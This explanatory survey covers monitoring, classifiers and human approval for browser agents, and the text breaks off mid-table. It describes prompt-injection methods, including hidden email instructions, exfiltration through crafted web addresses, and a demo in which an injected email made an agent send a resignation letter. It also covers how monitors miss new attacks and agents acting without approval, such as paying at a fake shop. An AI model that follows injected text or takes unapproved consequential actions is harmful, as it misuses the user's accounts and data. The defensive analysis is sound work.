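# Runtime monitoring and human review of web-browsing AI agents

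## How a browser agent works and where its actions can be checked

A browser agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a person by reading web pages and operating a browser. The person describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it finishes or gives up. Some agents are built into a browser, like the one in Perplexity's Comet. Others, like Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, are extensions added to a browser the person already has.

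Browser agents are a young technology. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes an early version, based on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that worked from screenshots alone and counted pixels to work out where to click. It scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of general computer use on which people score about 70–75%. OpenAI released a browser agent, Operator, as a research preview in January 2025. Rijo (2026) reported in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that since October 15, 2026, ChatGPT's Chrome extension has been able to operate a user's open tabs, typically on sites where the user is already signed in.

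### The loop

A browser agent consists of a language model, which chooses actions, and ordinary software called the harness, which carries them out. Anthropic's developer guide, *Browser use tool*, describes how they work together. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available operations, such as opening an address, reading a page, clicking or taking a screenshot. The model replies with one or more proposed actions. The harness runs them in the browser and sends back the results, which may include page text, an image, a list of open tabs or an error message. The model uses these results to propose the next actions. According to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), the loop ends when the agent completes the task, cannot make progress or decides to stop.

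The model can read a page in two ways. In the first, the harness turns the page's code into text and labels each link, button and field, so that the model can request a click on element 4, for example. In the second, the model gets a screenshot and gives the coordinates to click. The first method misses controls on some pages because they are drawn as a picture, which leaves nothing in the code to label. The second gives what Anthropic called a "flipbook" view, which misses a notification that appears briefly between two screenshots. Many agents combine both methods.

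Both methods also discard the browser's information about who wrote each part of the page. Outside companies supply content on 92% of web pages, according to figures cited in *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026). The browser tracks where much of this content comes from and limits what one party's code can do to another's content. Iqbal points out that once the harness has flattened the page for the model, an outside company's advertisement and the site's own checkout button are both just text.

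The model in this loop only proposes actions, and the harness executes them, so the harness can hold an action while a person or another program reviews it. This check is easy to misplace, though, because a model may return several actions in one reply (click the box, type the text, press Enter) that together can complete something important. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* therefore advises developers who want human confirmation to require it before each action in the batch.

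The agent also carries a history from page to page. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) notes that data from one site may remain available to the agent after it moves to another. The task sequence, which research papers usually call a trajectory, is everything the agent saw and did from the request to the end of the task.

### A refund request, step by step

Suppose a user types: "find the order number in my email and request a refund from the shop." The agent might proceed like this:

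1. Open the user's webmail, which is already signed in.
2. Search the inbox for the shop's name.
3. Open the order confirmation and read the order number.
4. Go to the shop's website and find the refund form.
5. Fill in the order number and a reason.
6. Submit the form.
7. Report back to the user.

Only step 6 is a consequential action, meaning one that changes something outside the agent's session, but problems may start earlier. If the user has bought from the shop twice and the agent opens the wrong confirmation at step 3, the form at step 6 will still look normal. In steps 2 and 3, the agent also reads text that anyone with the user's email address could have written.

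The task also requires access to the user's accounts, since a signed-out agent could do little more than read the shop's returns policy. Once the agent is signed in, its clicks count as the user's own. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes how saved logins and automatic form filling let an agent send mail, post and pay under the user's identity. Iqbal argues that web security was never designed for this because it assumes a human behind each action. For example, browsers wait for a click before they allow a pop-up, ask before letting a site use the camera, and display the site's address for the user to read. A signed-in agent can become what security researchers call a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into using authority it holds for someone else.

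Companies have found ways to give agents less of that authority. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a separate browser where users add their logins site by site, with banking and email left out unless the user adds them. For our refund task, the user would have to add the email login. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reports that OpenAI's cloud browser stores the cookies that keep a session open but no passwords. This protects the password, but an agent inside an open session can still do much of what the account's owner can.

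### Three sources of harm

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied Operator, identifies three sources of harm: users who ask for something harmful, model mistakes, and hostile websites.

A malicious user might ask an agent to request refunds on other people's orders. OpenAI trained Operator to refuse such requests, and in the company's own tests it refused 97% of tasks involving illicit activity. Asking the user to approve each action doesn't prevent this kind of misuse, because the user would approve it, so the provider or the shop has to catch it.

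Agents can make mistakes even when nobody has bad intent. OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled everyday tasks and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took only minutes to undo. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially severe, and included an email to the wrong recipient, a food order with the wrong item and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The sample is small and the model is almost two years old, so the results are better evidence of the kinds of mistakes agents make than of how often current agents make them.

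A hostile website may simply be a scam. Iqbal describes a test in which researchers built a fake Walmart online shop and sent Comet there to buy an Apple Watch. Sometimes the shop's realistic appearance was enough for the agent to enter the user's stored address and card number and pay without checking with anyone.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection goes further. It is text in a page, email or file that an agent mistakes for instructions from its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares it to phishing, with the agent as the target instead of the person. (Atlas was OpenAI's own browser; Hale (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*, reported its closure after ten months.)

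The attack works because the model receives both the user's request and the emails it reads as text. Websites have long stripped out malicious code that outsiders insert. Iqbal explains that an injected instruction passes through such filters because it contains no code.

In the refund task, an attacker could send the user an email that mentions the shop, so that the agent's search finds it. The email could say that refunds now require forwarding a recent bank statement to a certain address, perhaps in white text on a white background so that the user doesn't notice it. The agent, which has the mailbox open, may treat this instruction as part of its task.

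OpenAI deliberately produced a failure much like this one. It trained an AI attacker to search for prompt injections that worked against Atlas, and the attacker found one that used an email containing instructions to resign. When the user in the demonstration asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI then used the attack to train a more resistant model, but it does not expect prompt injection ever to be fully "solved". Anthropic also warns developers that Claude sometimes follows instructions in page content even when they conflict with the user's.

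### Where a check can sit

A runtime monitor is a program or model that watches an agent while it works and can issue a warning, pause the agent or block an action. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, sorts such checks by whether they run before, during or after execution. For a browser agent, it is useful to distinguish four points at which either a program or a person can check its actions.

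| Point of the check | What a program can do | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Content, before the agent reads it | Scan pages for injected instructions | Decide which sites the agent may open |
| An action, before it runs | Compare it with the request and block it | Approve or refuse it |
| The task, as it unfolds | Judge the steps so far together | Watch, and take over if needed |
| Many tasks, afterwards | Search records for signs of abuse | Investigate suspicious cases |

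*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes checks at several of these points in Google's browser. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories such as safe and unsafe, examines every page the agent sees for prompt injection. It runs at the same time as the model that plans the next action, so it does not keep that model from reading bad content, but it stops actions that would follow from it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then approves or vetoes each proposed action. The critic receives only a description of the action and none of the raw page content, which makes it hard for an attacker to reach through a web page but also gives it less information to judge by. It should be able to tell that forwarding a bank statement is not part of requesting a refund, but it is much less clear whether it could spot the wrong order number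 in the refund request.

A program can also pass the decision to a person. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, one classifier checks incoming content and another checks every action, and a flagged action is either blocked or held for the user's approval. The user has some control over these checks and approvals. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual approval mode, a mode with automatic checks and fewer prompts, and a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically.

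To prevent harm in the browser, a monitor that checks the task as a whole has to judge the unfinished sequence before the consequential action. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) presents a monitor that gathers an agent's actions and observations into one record and judges them together just before the agent replies to the user. Its designers chose that moment because a check after every step would slow the agent down. In the refund task, this check would come too late, because the agent submits the form at step 6 and replies at step 7. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes earlier monitoring, in which automated systems track an agent as it works and either halt it or call in a human. The human may already be watching, as with Operator, which required the user to supervise on sensitive sites such as email and paused when the user became inactive or left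 the page.

Review across many tasks comes too late to stop the refund, but it can reveal a pattern, such as one account requesting refunds from fifty shops. OpenAI planned both automated and human review of this kind for Operator. Such review depends on what records the company keeps. OpenAI's guide to its coding agent's browser extension, *Codex Chrome extension*, states that the company stores no separate complete record of the agent's actions in Chrome. It stores only what becomes part of the agent's working context, such as page text, screenshots and tool calls.

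### How to measure a check

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous, and a monitor flags 18 of the dangerous actions and 49 of the 980 harmless ones. The monitor's detection rate (which papers call recall) is the share of dangerous actions it flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Its miss rate is the other 10%. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it flags, 49 out of 980, or 5%. Its precision is the share of flagged actions that are dangerous, 18 out of 67, or about 27%, so nearly three-quarters of the actions it flags are harmless.

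The reason is that dangerous actions are rare. If *p* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

As *p* shrinks, precision falls, even though the monitor itself has not changed.

OpenAI's figures for Operator's prompt injection monitor show how much precision depends on how common attacks are. On 77 attacks from the company's own testing sessions, the monitor had a detection rate of 99% and a precision of 90%. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false alarm rate of about 0.34%. Attacks were common in the test that produced the 90% figure. If only one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, the same detection and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 3%, or more than thirty false alarms for each real one. The 99% detection rate describes attacks that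 OpenAI's testers had already found. When one testing session turned up new attacks, the detection rate fell to 79%, and the company took a day to update the monitor and bring it back to 99%.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per screen or per task. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.34% per screen means that roughly 10% of 30-screen tasks will have at least one.

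A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything detects everything. The more informative studies fix one rate and report the other. For example, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a 71% detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate for a lightweight monitor that watches for general failures such as loops and repeated tool errors.

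### Four views

Most products use several of these checks at once. The disagreement is over which should carry the most weight.

- **Human approval:** a person should approve each consequential action, because the user knows best what the user wanted.
- **Automated checks on actions:** a program should judge every action before it runs, because people stop paying attention when most of what they approve is harmless.
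- **Judging the sequence:** the check should cover the whole task sequence, because steps that look harmless one at a time can add up to something the user never asked for.
- **Limited reach:** the agent should have access to fewer sites, accounts and powers in the first place, because every check will sometimes miss.

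## Which browser tasks are high risk

All four views depend on distinguishing dangerous actions from routine ones. A user can approve just the important actions only if the agent can identify them, and an automated check needs a definition of what to look for. When OpenAI released Operator, it rated tasks and the actions within them by how much harm a bad outcome could do to the user or others, and how easily someone could reverse it.

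### Severity and ease of reversal

OpenAI gives the example of buying shoes. The agent searches for a pair, goes to the retailer's checkout and completes the purchase. Only the last step commits the user to anything, and if the agent buys the wrong pair, the user can usually return them. OpenAI let Operator do this but required a safeguard at the moment of purchase.

Email is harder to classify. Nobody can take back a message that the recipient has read, so email scores badly on reversibility, but the severity of a mistake depends on what the message contains. OpenAI counts a typo in a sent email as a very minor mistake, but sending a salary list to the wrong person is a serious one. The Send button looks the same in both cases, so an agent can't judge the severity from the button alone.

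The risk of a deletion depends on whether the website lets the user undo it and on what the agent deletes. Most webmail services keep deleted messages in a trash folder for a while, but emptying that folder is permanent. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, the user asks Operator to delete every email under the label "GitHub Notifications", and Operator selects them all and asks for confirmation before deleting them. Few people would miss those notifications, but deleting every email under a label called "Taxes" could do serious harm.

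Moving money is high risk on both criteria. OpenAI's example of a severe mistake is a large transfer to the wrong party, and getting the money back may depend on the recipient agreeing to return it. Operator refused all banking transactions and also refused to buy or sell shares. A user can buy back shares that an agent sold by mistake, but may have to pay a higher price and owe tax on the sale.

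These bans apply to whole categories, whatever the amount. Operator could buy a $300 pair of shoes after a confirmation but could not buy $50 of shares. This is crude but probably sensible, because it's much easier to recognise a brokerage site than to estimate how much a trade might lose. Operator also didn't always follow the bans. In test cases that OpenAI generated, it refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse.

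### WebGuard: can a model recognise a high-risk action?

A policy like this only works if something can recognise the risky action on a page it may never have seen before. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *WebGuard*, measured how well models do this. They collected 4,939 actions from 193 real websites in 22 domains, and had trained annotators give each action one of three labels:

- SAFE actions have trivial effects that the user can undo at once, such as following a link, using a search bar or typing a review without submitting it.
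- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as logging out, changing the language or adding an item to a cart.
- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, may affect other people, or carry legal, financial or ethical risk. Examples are posting a review, sending an email, scheduling a test drive and deleting an account.

Each annotator had up to an hour to explore a website and find every action that changed something. They carried out an action only when they couldn't otherwise tell what it would do, and could then revise its label. Three reviewers checked the results. About 22% of the actions had a final label of HIGH, but this is weak evidence of how often agents encounter such actions in ordinary use, because the annotators were looking for them.

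The HIGH label covers actions that are significant or irreversible, so an email about lunch gets the same label as deleting an account. A product that required approval for every HIGH action would make users approve many trivial emails.

The SAFE label also has a gap. Typing a review without submitting it is harmless, but typing sensitive data may not be, because a page's code can read a field before the form is submitted. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents, therefore treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it.

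Zheng and colleagues gave each model the page, the proposed action and the definitions, and asked it to label the action. They used four test sets, which differed in how unfamiliar the material was to a model trained on the rest of the data. The table below shows the detection rate for HIGH actions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received either a screenshot or a text version of the page, and the table gives the better result. The last two columns show Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, before and after further training on 1,982 of the labelled actions.

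| Test set | Actions | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Small model, before training | Small model, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little-visited websites | 143 | 48% | 14% | 86% |
| New domains (social and entertainment) | 1,669 | 41% | 22% | 67% |
| New websites in familiar domains | 650 | 59% | 21% | 90% |
| New actions, mostly on familiar websites | 495 | 47% | 20% | 83% |

Without extra training, even the large models GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 each detected fewer than 60% of HIGH actions on every test set, often labelling them SAFE or LOW. GPT-4o-mini detected 78% in one configuration on the last test set, but it labelled only 6.5% of the LOW actions there correctly, probably because it rated many minor actions as serious. Models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate overall but tended to miss more of the HIGH actions.

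Models also overestimated some risks. They labelled intermediate steps of a US passport application as HIGH, although nothing happens until the applicant submits the form, and gave the same label to a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page. In both cases, the models seem to have based the label on the action's associations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models lacked a grounded understanding of what a click does to a page.

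Extra training raised the small model's accuracy across the three labels from 37% to 80%, and it outperformed models many times its size. But it still missed a third of the HIGH actions in domains it had not trained on, where a browser agent will often work. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% detection rate too low where money or legal commitments are at stake, since one risky action in 20 would go undetected. Their main results also don't include a false alarm rate for HIGH actions, so it's hard to say how often this model would interrupt a user unnecessarily.

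These scores are dated, because all the models are from 2025 or earlier. Later results come from different tests, so they don't directly show how much has improved. *OSGuard* (2026) covers computer use in general and tests how well systems classify actions as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 48% of the unsafe actions, and 77% of the actions it labeled unsafe were unsafe. DeAction, a separate guardrail system, had slightly higher precision (82%) but detected only 21% of the unsafe actions. GPT 5.1 detected relatively many unsafe actions but missed many that were unrelated to the task. Neither Claude Sonnet 4.5 nor GPT 5.1 was the strongest model in that test, and both are about a year old, so today's best models may well do better.

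*Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) presents SafeWebWorld, which takes an explicit policy as part of its input and sorts actions into execute, ask or block. Including the policy makes sense because a fixed label can't capture what the user has authorised. WebGuard, for example, labels posting a review HIGH even if the user wrote the review and asked the agent to post it.

### What current products refuse, confirm and allow

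The main products differ in which tasks they treat as high risk. The table shows their rules as of late 2026, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* and *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, and Anthropic's safety and permissions guides. "No specific rule" means the help pages give none for that category, though a general rule may still apply.

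| Task | ChatGPT's browsers | Claude in Chrome | Gemini in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Asks before opening any new site by default; confirms payments | Asks before opening financial sites; refuses transactions | Asks before opening sensitive sites; user completes transactions |
| Investments | No specific rule; confirms financial commitments | Refuses trades | No specific rule; user completes transactions |
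| Medical sites | No specific rule | Allowed, but Anthropic advises against it | Asks before opening sensitive sites |
| Sending email | Confirms | Depends on the approval mode | Confirms |
| Passwords | User types them where the model can't see them | 1Password can fill them in, unseen by the model | Google Password Manager can fill them in, with permission and unseen by the model |
| Downloads | Chrome extension can download files | Normally asks; refuses files from untrusted sources | No specific rule |

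The table describes what each company intends its product to do, and some of these rules are firmer than others. Google writes that Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation and "may" hand over a task. Parker says the check for banking and medical sites compares the address with a fixed list, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Recognising that a click will complete a purchase is harder, and Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" in that case.

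Anthropic's documents also conflict on whether Claude may enter sensitive data. One forbids it entirely, while Anthropic's permissions guide allows it with the user's explicit approval. The guide prohibits Claude from permanently deleting anything, including by emptying the trash.

OpenAI's guide for developers is more detailed than any of the consumer rules and sorts actions into three levels. Only the user may take the final step of changing a password or bypass a browser's security warning. The agent must always ask before it deletes data, sends a message, completes a financial transaction, installs software, changes who has access to an account or takes an action related to medical care. Permission in the original request is enough for a third group, which includes uploading files and logging in to a site the user named.

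Severity and difficulty of reversal explain most, but not all, of this list. An agent must always ask before subscribing the user to notifications, even though a subscription takes seconds to undo. Sharing a file can't be reliably undone, yet the agent can upload one without asking again if the original request allowed it. The difference may be that a user who asks for a particular file to be uploaded has already told the agent what they want, whereas a website can add a subscription to almost any task.

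### How the lines moved

The rules have changed quickly, mostly towards giving agents more freedom. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) reported that Anthropic blocked financial services entirely when it began testing Claude in Chrome with 1,000 subscribers in August 2025. By late 2026, Claude asked for permission to open financial sites instead.

Anthropic's rule on purchases has become stricter. In the 2025 pilot, Claude could buy things if the user confirmed the purchase. Anthropic's current guide prohibits purchases and financial transactions whatever permissions the user has given, although Claude can now visit bank websites.

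OpenAI's products show a similar loosening, with some steps back along the way:

- In January 2025, Operator refused banking transactions and share trades, and required the user to watch while it worked on email sites.
- ChatGPT agent, which came later that year, kept much the same rules. ITPro's *Everything you need to know about OpenAI’s new agent for ChatGPT* reported that it refused bank transfers and needed active supervision to send an email.
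- The Atlas browser could use sites where the user was signed in, but its agent could not download files or install extensions. It also paused on financial sites to make sure the user was watching, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*.
- In July 2026, OpenAI launched the cloud browser with much tighter limits. It worked only on public pages, and OpenAI stated that it would stop if a site required a login or a payment.
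- By late November 2026, the cloud browser could use sites that require a login, and OpenAI listed payments among the actions it takes after a confirmation. The login stays active for later tasks until it expires.

International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs* (2026) reported in October that the ChatGPT extension for Chrome had about 7 million users and could download files, which the agent in Atlas could not.

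These changes don't necessarily mean that banking or email has become safer for agents. Better models and safeguards may be part of the reason for them, but companies also compete for users, and a browser agent that can't log in to anything isn't very useful. The changes clearly give users more responsibility for catching mistakes. When an agent asks for confirmation of a bank transfer instead of refusing it, the user has to notice if the amount or recipient is wrong.

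### When the task is riskier than its actions

These rules all deal with particular actions or websites, but some tasks are risky even though each action in them looks harmless. WebGuard rates one action at a time and assumes that nobody is attacking the agent, so its labels can't identify these tasks.

The most important case is a task that combines private data, text written by outsiders and a way to send data out. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives two examples. In the first, the user asks an agent to research apartments, and hidden instructions in a listing can make it recommend a worse one. In the second, the user asks the agent to reply to last night's emails, and malicious instructions in one of them may make it find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The second attack can do more harm because the agent has access to private data and an easy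 way to send it out.

"A way to send data out" includes opening a web address, not just sending email. Suppose an injected instruction tells the agent to search the mailbox for an account number and then open a web address that contains it. Both actions are SAFE under WebGuard's definitions, but the website's owner can read the number as soon as the agent visits. OpenAI's developer guide treats opening such an address as sending data. Parker describes a fixed rule in Chrome that guards against this by limiting addresses written by the model to known, public ones.

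Removing one of the three is often enough. For example, OpenAI recommended Atlas's logged-out mode for holiday research, because an agent that only compares hotels doesn't need the user's accounts. It will still read whatever hotel owners and reviewers have written, but it has much less private information to leak.

Open-ended requests add to the risk. OpenAI warns against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. Forwarding a bank statement is plainly not part of a refund request, but if the user asked the agent to "deal with my inbox", almost any action on an email might be part of the task. Open-ended requests therefore weaken any check that compares actions with the request, such as Chrome's User Alignment Critic. They also make mistakes more likely when there is no attack.

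Anthropic also advises users to write specific prompts and to start with simple tasks. Neither company gives a figure for how much this helps, and OpenAI says this advice offers no guarantee. For example, in OpenAI's demonstration, Atlas sent a resignation letter even though the user had made a specific request for an out-of-office reply.

Repetition can also make a harmless action harmful. A user can easily restore a label removed from one email, but restoring thousands may be impossible in practice if the user doesn't remember which email had which. In two of the five serious errors in OpenAI's 100-task test of Operator, the model removed labels from emails in bulk. Repetition can harm other people as well. A request for a quote is normal business, but an agent that sends the same request to 500 companies is sending spam, and one that clicks on an advertisement thousands of times is committing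 click fraud. Google limits Gemini users to 20 tasks a day on one paid plan and 200 on another, which reduces the risk somewhat, but a single task can still contain many repetitions.

Long unattended runs give mistakes more time to do damage. ChatGPT's cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone, and pauses only when it needs information, a login or a confirmation. By contrast, Operator's rule for email stopped the agent when the user looked away.

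Whether an action can be reversed often depends on how soon someone notices it. A shop may cancel an order within the first hour, but by the next morning the parcel may be on its way. The chance of a serious mistake also grows with the number of tasks. In OpenAI's test of Operator without safeguards, 5% of tasks contained a mistake that was severe or hard to undo. At that rate, if mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake across ten tasks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Current agents probably make fewer mistakes than that, but people also leave them unsupervised for longer.

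### Rating a task

The criteria above can be turned into a rough procedure for rating a task's risk as low, medium or high. The procedure isn't based on any experiment.

1. List the consequential actions in the task. For each one, ask what a plausible mistake would cost and how long it would take to undo. Rate it low if a few minutes would fix it, medium if it would cost some money or effort, and high if the harm is serious and hard to reverse. The worst action sets the rating for the task.
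2. Check whether the agent will have private data, read text that outsiders can write and have some way to send data out. If all three are true, the task is high risk, whatever the result of step 1.
3. Otherwise, raise the rating by one level if the request is open-ended, if the agent will repeat an action many times, or if nobody will be around to notice a mistake while it can still be undone.
4. If the rating is high, look for a smaller version of the task and rate that.

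In the refund example, the only consequential action is submitting the form, and the most likely mistake is naming the wrong order. If that happened, the user would have to write to the shop and perhaps pay for an item again, so step 1 gives a medium rating at worst.

Step 2 makes this task high risk because the mailbox is full of private data and anyone who knows the address can put text into it. The agent could send data out in an email, in the refund form's reason box, or by opening a web address. The refund itself adds very little to the risk.

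That leaves step 4. The user could find the order number and paste it into the request, so that the agent needs only the shop's website. If the browser also keeps the agent on that site, the agent can't read a malicious email or the bank statements. The private data it can still see is mostly the user's address and order history, which the shop already has. The rating falls back to medium, but the user has to do the search they wanted the agent to do.

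## The case for human approval of each consequential action

The first reason to require human approval is that the user may know something the agent doesn't. In the refund example, suppose the user bought two jackets from the shop and wants to return the one that was too small. The request mentions only "the shop", and nothing in the mailbox shows which jacket didn't fit. Neither a better model nor a second model checking the first would solve this, because both would have the same emails. The user can settle it by glancing at the form before the agent submits it.

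The user also bears the consequences of the agent's actions. If an agent sends a curt email to a client, the client will blame the person whose name is on it. People differ in how much risk they'll accept to save time. One person might let an agent buy any train ticket under $50, while another wants to check every departure time. On this view, the user should therefore decide whether the agent goes ahead.

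Approval can also stop a bad action whatever caused it. A classifier that looks for prompt injection isn't designed to flag an agent's own mistake, such as a wrong date. But a user who sees a resignation letter addressed to their chief executive will refuse to send it, whether it came from a hidden instruction or a misread request. OpenAI introduced Operator's confirmations mainly to limit the model's own mistakes, and notes that they also act as "speed bumps" for attackers.

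Approving each consequential action also seems to take little effort. Only one of the seven steps in the refund task is consequential, so the user answers one question. Approving every click would take longer than doing the task by hand.

The argument covers only harm that passes through a recognisable final step, but an agent can leak data just by opening a web address.

### Confirmation, takeover and watch mode

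In a confirmation, the agent prepares an action and stops just before completing it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to send an email requesting a password reset. Operator writes the email and asks for approval before clicking Send. Because the model has replied with a question instead of a browser action, the harness has nothing to run and the draft stays on the screen. The user can read it, then approve, refuse or correct it.

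This kind of pause depends on the model recognising that an action is consequential. OpenAI trained Operator to request approval before such actions, but it may click without approval if it fails to recognise one.

Originally, training fixed the rules for when the model should ask for confirmation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes how the model now receives a written confirmation policy in its system message, the instructions it gets before the user's request. OpenAI can revise the policy quickly, and developers can adjust it for their own products, but OpenAI's rules for high-risk actions still apply. The same method could let users make the policy stricter for themselves, which would suit this view well, but OpenAI did not offer that option at release.

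In a takeover, the user performs the step. Parker shows Gemini in Chrome shopping for a T-shirt. Gemini stops at the payment page and displays a "Take over task" button and a box for further instructions. The user can then complete the payment, and in other tasks can hand control back afterwards. Takeover is most common for logins and payments, where it also keeps passwords and card numbers away from the model.

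One advantage of takeover over confirmation is that the user works on the real page, sees the shop's own total and delivery address, and doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of them. Users can still be defrauded, however, because they may type their card number into a convincing fake shop themselves.

Both methods need a rule for what happens when the user doesn't answer. According to the AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent*, the agent can ask the user for feedback and in some cases continue without it. Continuing is reasonable if the question is which hotel looks nicer, but the agent has to treat silence as a refusal when the action is consequential.

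Watch mode paused Operator on email sites when the user looked away, without relying on the agent to ask for approval, and the user could resume the task on returning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a stricter version. Once the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a signed-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. This makes sense because the agent still has the contents of the emails after it moves to another site.

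OpenAI compares using watch mode on a bank's website to keeping your hands on the wheel of a self-driving car. The main benefit is that the user can catch actions the agent failed to flag. But watch mode doesn't hold each action for approval, so the user has to react before the agent clicks, and an agent can fill in and submit a form within seconds. The software can detect whether the tab is open and the user is active, but not whether the user is following what the agent does.

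### When Chrome asks

Parker describes three triggers for a confirmation in Chrome. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on the fixed list of banking, medical and other sensitive sites. It also asks when the agent signs in through Google Password Manager. Finally, when the agent determines that it is about to do something consequential, such as making a purchase or sending a message, it tries to pause and either asks for permission or has the user complete the step.

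Chrome's fixed list is the hardest trigger to fool, because text on a web page can't change which sites are on it. But the list can't cover every site that holds sensitive data. Chrome also prompts the user early, when they know that the agent wants to open a bank's website but not what it will do there. The password trigger is similarly dependable, but it doesn't fire when the user is already signed in.

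Model judgment fills these gaps because it can respond to a page that isn't on any list, but it is the least reliable of the three. The models that Zheng and colleagues tested in 2025 often labelled high-risk actions as safe or minor, and an agent with the same weakness would fail to ask for approval.

The refund task shows how much can depend on the third trigger. The user is already signed in to webmail, so the agent doesn't need the password manager, and the shop is not a bank or a clinic. Unless the webmail site is on the list, Chrome would not ask the user anything before step 6, and would ask then only if the model classifies the form as consequential. Chrome also logs each step as it happens, and the user can stop the task at any time, but the log helps the user intervene only if someone is reading it.

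### Operator's tests

OpenAI published the most detailed early figures on how much confirmations help. Its test of 100 everyday tasks without safeguards turned up 13 errors, of which five were hard to reverse or possibly severe:

- an email to the wrong recipient
- two cases of removing email labels in bulk
- a medication reminder with the wrong date
- a food delivery order with the wrong item

OpenAI reports that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. If the same reduction applied to the five serious errors, they would occur in roughly one in 200 tasks instead of one in 20. Both numbers are rough because, with only five cases in 100, the true rate without safeguards could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

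OpenAI also doesn't explain how it calculated the 90%. The figure is close to how often the agent asked for confirmation when it should have, so the company may have assumed that users who are asked always catch the mistake. If so, 90% is the upper limit for confirmations with this agent, because some users will approve a wrong action.

A second test covered 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in an average of 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI doesn't report how often Operator asked unnecessarily, so the test shows little about how many questions a user would have to answer.

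Operator also refused 94% of the tasks that OpenAI had ruled out, such as bank transfers, and it could still ask for confirmation before making a transfer it had failed to refuse. If the two safeguards failed independently, both would fail on about 0.5% of such tasks (6% missed refusals × 8% missed confirmations). The real figure is probably higher, because a model that doesn't recognise a page as a bank transfer is unlikely to refuse or ask for confirmation.

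### Later agents

OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model, and repeated the confirmation test. Later system cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), report similar figures. The table shows how often each agent asked for confirmation when it should have.

| Agent or model | Date | General score | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
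|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (GPT-4o) | January 2025 | 92% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Operator (o3) | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | Not reported |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The rows aren't fully comparable. OpenAI calls the 91% for ChatGPT agent an underestimate, because the test counted many correct confirmations as failures. The 2026 figures come from a new version of the test.

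Still, the results suggest that these agents almost always ask before a payment, and that most of the misses involve other kinds of action. That helps the case for approval, since failing to ask about a payment usually matters more than failing to ask about a calendar entry. But even an agent that scores 100% may sometimes fail to ask. The original 607 tasks averaged about 30 per category. If around 30 of them were financial transactions, a perfect score would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%.

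GPT-5.2 Thinking, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 all had a general score of 94% on the new test, even though each was more capable than the last. Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks got worse for a time, falling from 98% with the o3 version of Operator to 89% with ChatGPT agent.

These tests measure whether the agent asks for approval, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether asking prevents harm. OpenAI gave its models browser and office tasks designed to cause mistakes through ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, though every task could be completed safely. It ran the tasks with and without the written confirmation policy that users get by default.

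| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
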